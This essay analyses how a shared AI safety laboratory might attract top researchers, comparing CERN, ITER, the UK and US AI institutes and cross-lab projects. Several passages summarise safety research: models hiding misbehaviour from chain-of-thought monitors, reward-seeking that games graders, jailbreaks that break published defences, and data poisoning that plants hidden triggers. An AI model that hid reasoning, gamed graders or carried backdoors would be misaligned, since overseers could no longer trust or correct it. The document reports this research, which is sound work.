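Bernard Bigot, who had run France's atomic energy commission, asked for more authority when he became ITER's director-general in March 2015. The heads of the agencies joined him on an executive board to settle disputes. He got a reserve fund that let him pay for design changes without asking each agency. He also put central and agency staff into joint teams for some of the most difficult components.

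In 2016 an independent group reviewing ITER for its council found that management had improved considerably. The US Department of Energy reached a similar view that May and recommended that the United States stay in the project for the time being. The same year, ITER set 2025 as the date for its first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion happens. It missed that date because workers had to repair vessel sections that didn't fit together accurately and replace cracked cooling pipes, and the pandemic caused further delays. In 2024 ITER announced that research would start in 2034. Bigot's reforms made it easier to settle disputes over parts but couldn't undo years of dividing the work for political reasons.

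A safety laboratory would face a problem like ITER's if the labs kept control of their models and computers. Its director might recruit a strong researcher like Ruth, then spend months persuading four companies to run her experiment. Her friends at the labs would hear that she had little to do, which could make them less willing to join.

### Why strong scientists go

People who want to study particle collisions at the highest energies have to go to CERN, and this is probably its main appeal. Evrard summarises a survey in which people from underrepresented countries called CERN the best place to be in particle physics. They also mentioned its reputation, its international atmosphere and the freedom to design their own work. CERN had 21,255 applicants for 213 staff vacancies in 2025, about a hundred for each. That ratio is weak evidence of how good the applicants were, and most physicists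 who use CERN never apply for a staff job.

Scientists can also publish what they find. CERN's staff rules require the director-general's written permission for public statements about how the organisation works, but exempt communications directly related to its scientific work. This distinction would be hard to apply at a safety laboratory, because a paper showing that a member's model deceives its testers would be scientific work, but the member might well see it as a public statement about how the company works.

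Exemption from national income tax helps to attract staff but not most users. CERN, EMBL and ITER are intergovernmental bodies, and their employees generally pay no national income tax on their salaries, although some such bodies charge an internal tax. Users receive their salaries from their home institutions and usually pay tax in their home countries. Some used to receive a living allowance with a certificate that protected it from national tax. In 2020 CERN approved a new allowance without the certificate, which left some users worse off, according to the CERN Staff Association. Yet CERN had about 1,200 more users at the end of 2025 than at the end of 2020, though the pandemic may have lowered the earlier figure.

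Companies compete with CERN for the engineers who build its magnets and the programmers who handle its data, though not for physicists to study the Higgs boson. Evrard (2025) writes in *Does the five-yearly review at CERN guarantee the laboratory's attractiveness?* that Swiss high-tech companies paid on average 41 per cent more than CERN in 2010, 31 per cent more in 2015 and 9 per cent more in 2021. Evrard was speaking for the Staff Association, which wants higher pay. Despite the pay gap, fewer than 2 per cent of staff resign each year, though the number has been rising. Pensions, permanent contracts and children settled in local schools are probably part of the reason so few leave.

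CERN's shortage of German staff may be due as much to distance and language as to competition from well-paid jobs in German industry. France and Switzerland, whose border runs through CERN's site, both have more than twice the share of staff that their contributions would imply, even though Swiss industry also pays well. Some respondents in the survey also complained that CERN no longer offered engineers and technicians cutting-edge technology. A safety laboratory could face the same complaint, because its strongest candidates would all know what technology the frontier labs have.

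The pay gap would also be much larger. EMBL spent about €240 million on staff in 2025, or roughly €120,000 per full-time equivalent. The $250 million that Meta reportedly offered one AI researcher over four years would have covered most of that total. Ruth's supposed $4.5 million a year in salary and shares is more than twenty times a public salary of $200,000. A scientist's love of her subject may well outweigh a 41 per cent difference in pay, but few people have had to choose between two jobs when one paid twenty times as much as the other.

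The fusion industry's growth makes it possible to test how much competing employers matter. When ITER began, governments paid for nearly all large fusion research. Private companies have since raised billions of dollars, including more than $1.8 billion by Commonwealth Fusion Systems in 2021, and they need many of the same specialists. ITER could publish how many engineers resigned each year before and after 2021, and how many of them joined fusion companies. If the best-rated engineers left first, a safety laboratory should expect to lose its best researchers first too.

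### What a safety laboratory could copy

The labs could adopt CERN's contract of association with few changes. A researcher would keep their employer, vesting shares and promotion prospects while spending an agreed part of their time on shared work. But the contract wouldn't make the lab want to release them. Universities already want their physicists at CERN because questions such as the Higgs boson are central to a physics department's work. A frontier lab would have to decide that a shared safety problem was just as central to its own.

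Tax-free pay would need a treaty or a special law, and would achieve little. A tax-free salary of $400,000 is worth about as much as a taxed salary of $700,000 in California, which is still far below Ruth's income. American citizens would often owe US tax on it anyway.

Prestige is easier to build, but it takes a long time. CERN's comes from discoveries that took decades, and EMBL's comes partly from people who became famous after they left. A new laboratory would have to rely on the reputations of its first researchers. It could promise them open publication from the start, provided its member labs gave up any right to block embarrassing results.

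The labs' computers and newest models are the hardest things to replace. CERN owns the LHC and decides who may use it. It gives its users access to both the data and the site, and registers some other participants for remote access to the data only. A safety laboratory would have to ask its members for every such permission. To avoid this, proposals named after CERN often give the new body large computers of its own, but even very large computers wouldn't give it the methods that the labs use to train their best models.

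A shared laboratory could still have one instrument that no lab has, a collection of rival companies' models whose internal states researchers could compare. Each lab can now study the internal states of only its own models. At the shared laboratory, Ruth could run her detector of false answers on four companies' models in one afternoon, which she could do nowhere else. Even if each lab contributed only a year-old model, with its internal states open to approved visitors, interpretability researchers would have a reason to come that no single lab could match with a larger salary.

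## Who has joined the government AI institutes

Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute can compare reasoning traces (the text in which a model works through a problem before answering) from several labs' models, according to the institute's 2026 job advertisement, *Research Engineer/Research Scientist*. They also test models before the labs release them. The US government has a similar but much smaller institute. The two institutes are among the few places where a researcher can leave a frontier lab and still study several labs' newest models.

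### The first hires in London

The UK institute grew out of a 2023 Downing Street meeting between the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a *New York Times* article in The Star. It began as a taskforce and became the AI Safety Institute that November. The government gave it its present name in 2025.

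The AI Security Institute's first research leaders were mostly academics. According to its timeline, it had recruited professors from Oxford and Cambridge by September 2023 and a leader from OpenAI by the end of October. The OpenAI recruit was Jade Leung, who had run the company's governance team. In February 2024 the institute had 23 technical researchers and aimed to have 50 to 60 by the end of the year, according to its chair (Hogarth, 2024, *AI Safety Institute*). The number passed 30 that May. The institute now says it has more than 100 technical researchers, though The Star put its entire staff at roughly 100 in May 2026.

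Geoffrey Irving's arrival in early 2024 mattered more than the head count. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and then at Google DeepMind, and is best known for debate, a form of scalable oversight in which two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question and a person judges. When Hogarth began hiring in July 2023, a potential recruit told him, "I don't know if you'll ever get someone like Geoffrey Irving". Seven months later Hogarth announced that Irving was joining, and in the same report he invited applications from other researchers who wanted to work with Irving, Leung and their colleagues.

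The institute's staff grew quickly after Irving joined, as the optimists would predict. But by then the institute also had plenty of money and early access to models, so his arrival doesn't explain all of the growth. Leung's move is weaker evidence, because governance is a different skill from the technical research a shared effort would need most.

Hogarth's main measure of recruitment was the team's total years of frontier AI experience, which rose from 150 to 168 between November 2023 and January 2024. Like SEMATECH's head counts, this total doesn't measure how strong the researchers were. Irving had eight years in machine learning, so he would add as much to it as any engineer with eight years.

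Many of the later recruits are probably much less senior. The advertisement is for a team that studies whether models hide their reasoning or behave differently when tested, and the institute expects to appoint at the second-lowest of five pay levels. The advertisement mentions that the institute employs alumni of Anthropic, OpenAI and DeepMind, without saying how many. Xander Davies, who heads the team that attacks models' safeguards, is a 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard, choosing the institute over a technology job in San Francisco. Junior recruits can still be strong, as Davies's team broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. But when the institute hires someone like Davies, the labs lose only a potential recruit.

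### What the UK institute can offer

Most of the institute's offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. About half of the top salary is a technical allowance on top of ordinary civil service pay. The institute also contributes 28.97 per cent of base salary to a pension, or about £20,700 a year at the top level. In two years there, Ruth would earn roughly $390,000, not counting the pension, while her lab would pay her $9 million over the same period.

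The Star reports that many staff gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, a decision he called "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and perhaps $900 billion by May 2026. If we ignore dilution from new shares, a $100,000 stake would have grown to more than $22 million over that period.

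The institute has a budget of £66 million a year, about $88 million, and priority use of public computers that cost more than £1.5 billion. That is generous by government standards, but giving 100 people as much AI use as OpenAI's median researcher would take about two-thirds of the budget at list prices. The public computers can run models whose weights anyone may download, but not the labs' private models.

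The labs have been fairly open with the institute. In April 2026 it was the only government body outside the United States to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, a model that Anthropic had withheld from the public because of its hacking ability, and the institute published its findings within a week. Accounts differ on how much the labs share. The institute says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", while The Star says its researchers are not told how the top models are trained. Both could be right if the labs discuss their safety methods but not how they train their models.

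The advertisement offers Ruth interpretability work and experiments on downloadable models, but it doesn't promise access to the internal states of the labs' own models. This would be a serious limitation if her detector failed on a rival's model because of how that model was trained.

She would, however, have the "freedom to pursue research bets without product pressure" and opportunities to publish. She might not be able to publish all her work, because the institute shares a lot of its research only with certain agencies and companies.

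### How long the lab recruits stayed

Adam Beaumont, the institute's interim director, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete, a long-standing government adviser and start-up founder, became director, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*. The new chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, had spent a decade in government departments.

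At the end of September, Leung gave up her full-time posts as the institute's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser. The Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026) attributes this to personal circumstances. She stays on as Vice-Chair and has a part-time fellowship at Stanford's Hoover Institution.

| Recruit | Previous employer | Government post | Time in post |
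|---|---|---|---|
| Jade Leung | OpenAI | UK: chief technology officer from May 2024, after joining in 2023 | About three years full-time at the institute |
| Geoffrey Irving | Google DeepMind | UK: research director, then chief scientist | More than two years by mid-2026 |
| Paul Christiano | A non-profit he founded after leaving OpenAI | US: head of AI safety | More than two years by mid-2026 |
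| Collin Burns | Anthropic | US: director | Four days |

Leung and Irving stayed at least as long as a typical SEMATECH assignee. Some of the academics left much sooner. David Krueger went back to university work after six months, and Rumman Chowdhury, announced as a research director in October 2023, had moved to a looser arrangement by February. These are only a few people, and a professor who keeps a university post can leave a government job more easily than someone who has resigned from a lab.

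A more useful figure would be the share of the institute's researchers who go to frontier labs each year. If many left for labs after two or three years, the institute would work like a secondment scheme that no lab has to approve. The researchers would have no guaranteed job to return to, but anyone who had tested every major lab's models would probably get several offers. Labs might then worry about what a departing tester knew. British civil servants need clearance for some outside jobs, and the government can impose a waiting period, which would protect a lab's secrets roughly as garden leave does.

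### Resignations and loans

Irving and Leung left their companies, and Hogarth described the institute's early recruits as people who had "chosen to leave industry and join us". Their moves are good evidence that some strong researchers will accept a large pay cut to do this work, but very little evidence about whether a lab would lend anyone. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, publicly welcomed the institute in 2023. Their companies also agreed to let governments test their models, but neither step required them to spare a researcher.

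The institute allows for staff on loan from other employers. According to its advertisement, benefits may differ for people who join through "other employment arrangements such as secondments". The advertisement doesn't include the names of those employers, so a secondee might come from a lab, a university or another part of government.

British law would allow a lab to lend a researcher to the government, and civil service rules normally let a department take a secondee for up to two years without an open competition. If the researcher's shares in the lab kept vesting during the secondment, she would have the same conflict of interest that led Hogarth to sell his shares.

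Lending a researcher to the US government is harder. The best-known route is the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets federal agencies borrow staff for up to two years and usually extend the loan for two more. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, suggests such assignments as a stopgap for the American institute. But the Act covers only state, local and tribal governments, universities, federally funded research centres and certain non-profits. That excludes for-profit companies such as Google, OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic. Anthropic, a public benefit corporation, has a stated social purpose but is still for-profit. A non-profit evaluator like METR might qualify if its work for governments met the Act's definition.

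One narrower option for a lab is a cooperative research and development agreement, under which a company and a federal laboratory share a project and the company can contribute staff who stay on its payroll. The American institute used these agreements for a large consortium it set up in 2024. Such an agreement might suit research on a shared tool, but it would be an awkward way to put an OpenAI employee on a team testing an unreleased Anthropic model.

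A lab researcher could also serve for part of the year as a special government employee. The ban on outside pay for government work wouldn't apply to her, so her lab could keep paying her, but the conflict-of-interest law would still bar her from tests that affected the value of her shares. To take a full-time post on an evaluation team, she would normally have to resign from the lab.

### Paul Christiano and the American institute

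The US Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In April 2024 the department named Paul Christiano the institute's head of AI safety. Christiano had led OpenAI's work on aligning language models and helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback.

The optimists cite Christiano alongside Irving, but only Irving came straight from a frontier lab. Christiano had left OpenAI in 2021 to found the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. His appointment still shows that a small government office could attract one of the best-known people in the field. He was still there in July 2026, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, which describes the office's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington.

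The US AI Safety Institute's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, a year after her appointment, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Kelly, a policy specialist rather than a researcher, joined Anthropic later that year. Staff at NIST, the institute's parent agency, were expecting layoffs when she left. Fortune (2025) reported that most of the institute's employees were still on probation, which typically lasts a year in federal jobs and makes dismissal much easier. A researcher who had just resigned from a lab to join the institute would also have been on probation.

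In June 2025 the U.S. Department of Commerce renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it more work on national security and foreign models. The department said the center's new duties included guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". By the end of September 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence".

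### Four days as director

In April 2026 the centre recruited Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He was known for research on detecting from a language model's internal states whether it treats a statement as true. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country to become the centre's director.

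Burns, a strong researcher, gave up his job and shares for a government post that he lost within a week. He started on a Monday, and the White House forced him out that Thursday, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a *Washington Post* report based on anonymous sources. White House officials were reportedly concerned about his time at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration, and some senior figures had not heard about his selection in advance. The Commerce Department, however, told Mitchell for *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) that it had thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and had "decided to move in a different direction" while he was still going through the hiring process.

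At SEMATECH, the host rarely kept good engineers out. Burns was willing to come, and his old lab either agreed or couldn't stop him, but the host turned him away because of where he had worked. Any government institute that recruits from frontier labs runs this risk when the government falls out with one of them. Borrowing staff from several labs would spread the risk but wouldn't protect a researcher whose lab was out of favour.

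His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. In November the centre still had no permanent leader, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press report. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, was acting director.

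The same report said the centre had stopped publishing its research, and that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. In June, the administration had told the centre to stop releasing its evaluations of frontier models. Budd (2026), a Republican senator, asked the White House to let the centre publish where possible. Some work still appeared, including a joint British and American assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which NIST put on its website in July and which Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, cites. But scientists who care about publishing, as many able ones do, could no longer count on being allowed to publish at the centre.

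NIST's *Careers at CAISSI*, updated on 30 September 2026, lists six teams at the centre, none of which is hiring.

### Why London had the easier time

Neither pay nor location explains the difference. The Institute for Progress puts the top of the normal federal scale at $195,200 a year, almost exactly £145,000, and NIST can pay senior researchers more. An applicant at the level expected in the British advertisement would get only £85,000 to £95,000. Both institutes have offices in San Francisco.

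Funding accounts for much of the difference in size between the UK institute and the American centre. Transformer reports that the UK institute has almost six times the money and more than three times the staff. The Associated Press excludes a temporary loan that raised the American centre's funds from $10 million to about $15 million this year, so it puts the centre's budget at about an eighth of the British one. The Institute for Progress estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000, including overheads. At that rate, $15 million would pay for about 43 people if the centre spent nothing on computing. But funding explains the number of posts better than the quality of the people in them. Christiano joined a small, new office, and Burns agreed to lead one whose budget was less than a quarter of what Meta reportedly offered a single researcher.

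The British institute can also hire from a larger pool. The American centre requires US citizenship, whereas the British one says it may be able to employ people of any nationality. Davies could move from Harvard to London, but a British graduate would need American citizenship to join the American centre. This restriction matters a good deal because many of the field's leading researchers in the United States were born abroad, though it can't have been decisive for Burns or Christiano.

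The institutes' missions may have mattered to some recruits. The British institute tests models for dangerous abilities and also studies alignment and the control of misbehaving models. The American centre's teams concentrate on evaluation, security and standards, so a researcher with a new idea for making models honest would probably fit in better in London. But Burns accepted the American job almost a year after the centre changed its name and emphasis, so the new mission didn't deter everyone.

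The most important difference between the British and American institutes is probably how their governments have treated them. The British institute has operated under three prime ministers from two parties, lost the department that housed it and changed its name, but each government kept funding it and letting it publish. In Washington, one change of president led to the removal of a new director, limits on publication and fears of layoffs. Researchers can't plan around a dismissal in their first week the way they can around a low salary, which they know before they resign from their labs.

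The comparison is limited because it covers only two institutes, which differ in several ways at once. It would help to know how many lab researchers turned down each institute's offers, and whether refusals in Washington rose after April 2026. The centre's hiring pause may make that impossible to measure for now.

The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill in Congress, would write the American centre's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. Transformer suggests that the added stability might attract more talent. The extra $5 million would pay for about fourteen people. But the centre would probably also need to guarantee its director a fixed term to persuade another researcher like Burns to give up their shares.

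## Joint safety work by researchers who stay at their labs

Since 2025, some of the most senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have worked together on safety while staying at their labs, though apparently not for long and mostly on subjects their companies didn't mind discussing. Researchers who collaborate this way don't run the risk that Collin Burns did when he gave up his shares to join the American institute and lost the post within a week.

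### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran safety tests on the other's models, and both published their results on 27 August. OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (OpenAI, 2025), while Anthropic tested four of the models then used in ChatGPT. OpenAI's staff accessed Claude through the public interface that paying customers use. Each company relaxed some of the outer safeguards that would have blocked the other's tests, but neither gave the other access to its models' internal states.

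Each company learned something about how its models compare with a rival's. When OpenAI asked factual questions designed to elicit made-up answers, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70 per cent. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini answered more often and got more wrong. Anthropic found that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 helped with simulated misuse more readily than o3 or Anthropic's own models did.

OpenAI named no individual authors. Anthropic named eight, including Samuel Bowman and Ethan Perez, who lead alignment research there, and Nicholas Carlini, one of the best-known researchers on attacks against machine-learning systems. They ran their tests in June and early July. If all eight had spent half their time on the exercise for five weeks, it would have taken 20 working weeks, compared with about 100 for lending one researcher for two years.

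The exercise was quick partly because OpenAI reused its existing tests with "minimal adjustments". In one test, OpenAI replayed to Claude, word for word, conversations that human attackers had used to get particular models to break their developer's rules. Claude resisted them well, even better than o3. But OpenAI cautions that the comparison isn't a strict one. Attackers who had spent two weeks studying Claude might have found quite different weaknesses, and a strong researcher on a long loan would have had time to look for them.

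*TechCrunch* reported that shortly after the tests, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, accusing OpenAI of breaking terms that forbid using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, said the cutoff was unrelated to the tests, and Carlini said he would like OpenAI's safety researchers to keep their access. Safety teams can evidently work together while their employers are in dispute, though the employers can end the arrangement at any time.

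### Papers with authors from several labs

In July 2025, 41 researchers published *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, about reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. A monitor, usually another AI model, can search this text for signs of misbehavior, such as a plan to cheat on a test. The researchers warned that labs could easily lose this ability. If a lab rewards a model for reasoning that looks harmless, the model may learn to leave out the parts that reveal misbehavior. Future models may also reason in internal numbers that nobody can read. The researchers asked developers to measure how well monitoring works on each model and to consider the results when deciding how to train and release it.

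Few shared laboratories could hope to recruit the people who signed. They included Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind; Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist; Mark Chen, its chief research officer; and Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez of Anthropic. But this was a position paper without new experiments, and a co-author could have contributed by reading a draft, sending a page of comments and agreeing to sign. If the two lead authors spent eight weeks each on it and the other 39 spent two days each, the average would be about four days per author, and the two leads would have done about half the work.

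The lead authors, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, did not work at frontier labs at the time. Korbak was at the UK's AI Security Institute and Balesni at Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Their employers had no model to sell, so they were well placed to get rival labs to agree on a text. Both later joined OpenAI, which dismissed them and a co-author, Jasmine Wang, in October 2026 in the dispute over sensitive information.

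*The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, clearly took more work. Its 14 authors, who included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, designed attacks suited to each of 12 published defences for language models. Most of the defences failed more than 90 per cent of the time, although their developers had mostly reported failure rates close to zero.

This collaboration is probably the best evidence that researchers can do substantial technical work together without leaving their labs. Two of the leading authors, Carlini at Anthropic and Milad Nasr at OpenAI, had been colleagues at Google, so they already knew how to work together. The defences were public, so nobody had to reveal how a lab protects its products. A project on each lab's unpublished defences might have been more useful, but it would have needed much more trust.

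Theory is also easy to share. In December 2026 Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework for how traits spread through a model during reinforcement learning. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward for its own sake.

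A simplified example shows why that might happen. Suppose a lab trains a model on 1,000 exercises. If they are all of one kind, a trick that works only on that kind can be rewarded 1,000 times. If there are 100 kinds with ten exercises each, such a trick can be rewarded only ten times, while a habit of working out what the grader wants could still be rewarded in all 1,000. The habit is therefore reinforced much more than any single trick.

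Researchers can write down a theory like this without revealing how their own lab trains its models. Testing whether it holds for the newest models is harder, because each lab would have to check it against its own training runs. The labs could do that privately and never share the results with one another.

### What labs show to outsiders

Labs have sometimes shown outside evaluators and governments more than they showed each other in the 2025 tests. In 2026 METR ran a pilot study of the risks from AI agents working inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Rivals would find it very hard to study these risks together, because how a company uses its newest models internally is one of the things it least wants competitors to know. METR sells no models, so a company risks less by answering its questions.

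An outside assessment requires little work from a lab's own researchers. They may have to explain systems, arrange access and check a draft for secrets, but the evaluator's staff can do most of the analysis. But the evaluator then also gains most of the experience of comparing companies. If METR noticed that one lab had solved a problem that another was struggling with, it might not be free to share the solution. Redactions like the ones Anthropic made to METR's October study would also keep other labs from learning much.

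The UK's AI Security Institute has had similar access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave its researchers "non-public tooling and safeguard details" so they could look for weaknesses, according to the institute's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*. OpenAI has said that the institute sent it more than a dozen detailed reports on safeguards against biological misuse. Both companies gave this access voluntarily, and each got free help from specialists who would not use what they learned to build a competing product.

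Google DeepMind agreed in December 2025 to do research with the UK AI Security Institute in addition to testing. In *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute*, Isaac and Larter (2025) promise access to the company's "proprietary models, data and ideas", joint publications and technical discussions. They don't specify how many researchers will take part or for how long. The agreement is a memorandum of understanding, which is usually not legally binding.

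The partners chose to study how to monitor models' reasoning, how models can harm a person's wellbeing even while following instructions correctly, and how AI might affect the economy. For the economic work, they plan to simulate real-world tasks and have experts score them. Google DeepMind can probably spare people fairly easily for the work on wellbeing and the economy, since much of it suits social scientists, and model launches seldom depend on them. Sparing people for the monitoring work is probably harder, because those who best understand the reasoning of the company's newest model are likely to be busy with that model.

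In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute published a joint study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants doctored documents in a model's training text. They trained models of several sizes from scratch, so Anthropic didn't have to open up its own models or share Claude's training data. About 250 doctored documents were enough to plant a hidden trigger in every model, even though the larger ones were trained on more ordinary text. But the largest had 13 billion parameters, which is much smaller than frontier models, so someone inside a lab would still have to test whether the result holds at full scale.

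### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum has a small staff and relies on specialists at its member companies for much of its technical knowledge. These specialists join working groups and comment on drafts, then go back to their usual work. The Forum's executive director, Chris Meserole, came from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. That background suits an organization that has to get competitors to agree on guidance.

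The Forum's AI Safety Fund began in 2023 with more than $10 million from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. It pays for research outside the companies, for example at universities. A grant might support an able academic for two years, but it doesn't free researchers at frontier labs from their other work. The fund is also small for this industry, since Meta reportedly offered Matt Deitke about $10 million for every two months of work.

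Members have been quicker to cooperate against a common threat. In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to exchange information about distillation, in which a company trains a model on the answers of another company's model. If Anthropic reports thousands of fake accounts asking Claude similar questions, OpenAI can look for the same pattern among its own users.

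In the contribution model, a lab loses almost nothing when its partners use this information, because that use hurts only companies outside the group. Security staff also do most of the work, and they can describe a suspicious account without describing how their own model works. This sharing is therefore weak evidence that the same labs would share a researcher like Ruth. Legal doubts still hinder it, and a Senate bill would let AI companies exchange information about such copying, and about loss of control over AI systems, without breaking competition law. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026), legislators had added the bill to the annual defence bill by September.

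### Staffing the planned standards authority

The Standards Authority for Frontier AI could become the labs' most ambitious joint body. It grew out of a proposal Demis Hassabis made in July 2026 for an American organisation to test the most powerful models before release. He wrote that industry would have to provide most of the funding "in order to attract world-class technical talent", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). That implies hiring at competitive salaries, but it doesn't commit his own company to lending anyone.

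Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Dario Amodei called for a slowdown that September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. They based their plan on FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. At first they wanted the government to take part, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration, Stan reports.

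The authority's need for strong researchers depends on whether it will test models itself. Its planners were still debating this in late September, according to 李 in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. Some of them doubted that the US government's centre had the resources to do all the testing frontier models need. If the authority only wrote standards and certified auditors, it could manage with a small permanent staff and part-time advice from the labs. To test new models thoroughly, it would need many experienced engineers, and would have to compete for them with METR, the government institutes and the labs that fund it.

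The people under discussion for its top posts mostly come from politics and business. The three companies have reportedly approached Sriram Krishnan about becoming chief executive, according to 金融界's *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). Krishnan is a former venture capitalist who advised the White House on AI until June 2026. Others under discussion include Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser. The planners have considered Beth Barnes, who founded METR, and Paul Christiano for science adviser. 李 cautions that the planners had not yet contacted everyone on the list.

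Barnes or Christiano might attract other researchers, as Geoffrey Irving seems to have done in London. But Irving took a full-time job leading research, whereas a science adviser might work for the authority only a few days a month. Appointing either Barnes or Christiano would not take a researcher from the three labs, although Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation.

The labs have a legitimate reason to staff the authority with outsiders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, and he would have a stronger case if their own employees ran the tests that every competitor had to pass. Hiring outsiders would make the authority look fairer, but fewer of its testers would know how labs train their current models.

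By early December the companies had not announced the authority's launch, its size or any plan to lend it researchers. Meanwhile they have made commitments that will need the same people. On 3 December the White House published deadlines it had agreed with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. Each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety and hire an outside auditor by the end of the month, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The pledges are voluntary, but companies that keep them will choose their auditors before the body meant to certify auditors exists, and will have a new reason to keep their best evaluators in-house.

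### How much the author lists prove

The record supports the view that strong researchers can do joint safety work without leaving their labs. Chief scientists have signed a paper with their competitors, and leading researchers have spent weeks testing a rival's models or breaking published defences. They could publish the results, and they kept their pay, their teams and their access to their own lab's models.

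A lab also loses very little by allowing this. A researcher who gives up a few days can drop her least urgent tasks, but one who gives up a whole year must drop her most important ones too. Suppose the loss to her lab rises with the square of the time she gives. If Ruth gave 5 per cent of her year, her lab would lose only one four-hundredth as much as if she gave all of it. If twenty researchers like her each gave 5 per cent, their labs' combined loss would be a twentieth of the loss from one full-time loan.

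Twenty researchers who each give one free afternoon a fortnight provide about as much work in a year as one full-time researcher. This works well for a task that people can divide, such as reviewing a set of tests, but the group would struggle with a problem that one person has to keep in mind for months. CERN's visiting scientists also stay employed by their home institutes, but those institutes commit to building a particular part of a detector over several years.

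None of these projects let one lab's researchers examine the internal states of a rival's current model. Ruth could have signed the paper on monitoring in July and returned to work on her launch the same afternoon, but finding out why her detector fails on another company's model would take months of her time and require details of the rival's training. The labs may have avoided such work because it takes too much time or reveals too much, or because nobody has yet proposed a good project. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, because they see only the projects that went ahead.

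Contribution statements would help show how much work senior researchers put into cross-lab papers. Many scientific journals already ask authors to state who designed a study, who ran the experiments and who only commented on the text. Cross-lab papers could also state roughly how many weeks each author spent and whether their lab relieved them of other work. If senior authors typically gave a month or more, the labs would already be contributing some of their scarcest talent. If they gave two days, their names would be closer to an endorsement, which can still be worth having because a chief scientist who has publicly asked developers to protect monitoring will find it harder to let his own company train its models in ways that undermine it.

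## Which designs would attract strong contributors

Researchers who stay at their labs can spare days or weeks for joint work, but finding out why Ruth's detector fails on a rival's model would take months. Many people who want safety researchers to work together for that long propose a "CERN for AI", but they use the name for such different institutions that readers can learn little from it about who would work there.

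### What people mean by a "CERN for AI"

The Simon Institute, a Geneva think tank on the governance of new technologies, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label "CERN for AI". A summary of its findings appears under the online essay *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, in a reply that the essay's author drafted with the AI model Claude. According to that summary, people use the label for a publicly funded counterweight to the commercial labs, an international institute that tests models, a way to give Europe competitive computing power, or a joint project to build frontier models.

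Scientific advisers to the European Commission meant something different, a facility to help academics use AI in their own research, according to Science|Business. The Future of Life Institute (2024), a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, described a single facility that would do frontier training runs for the world.

These institutions would need different people. A testing institute needs evaluators, and the British government has shown it can hire them. A computing centre mostly needs engineers who can build and run data centres. A public counterweight would have to compete with the labs for researchers. Only the joint project would need the labs to hand over their staff, and *A CERN for AI is a distraction* argues that merging rival labs would be far harder than founding a new institution. That seems right, because governments can found an institution without the cooperation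 of OpenAI or Google.

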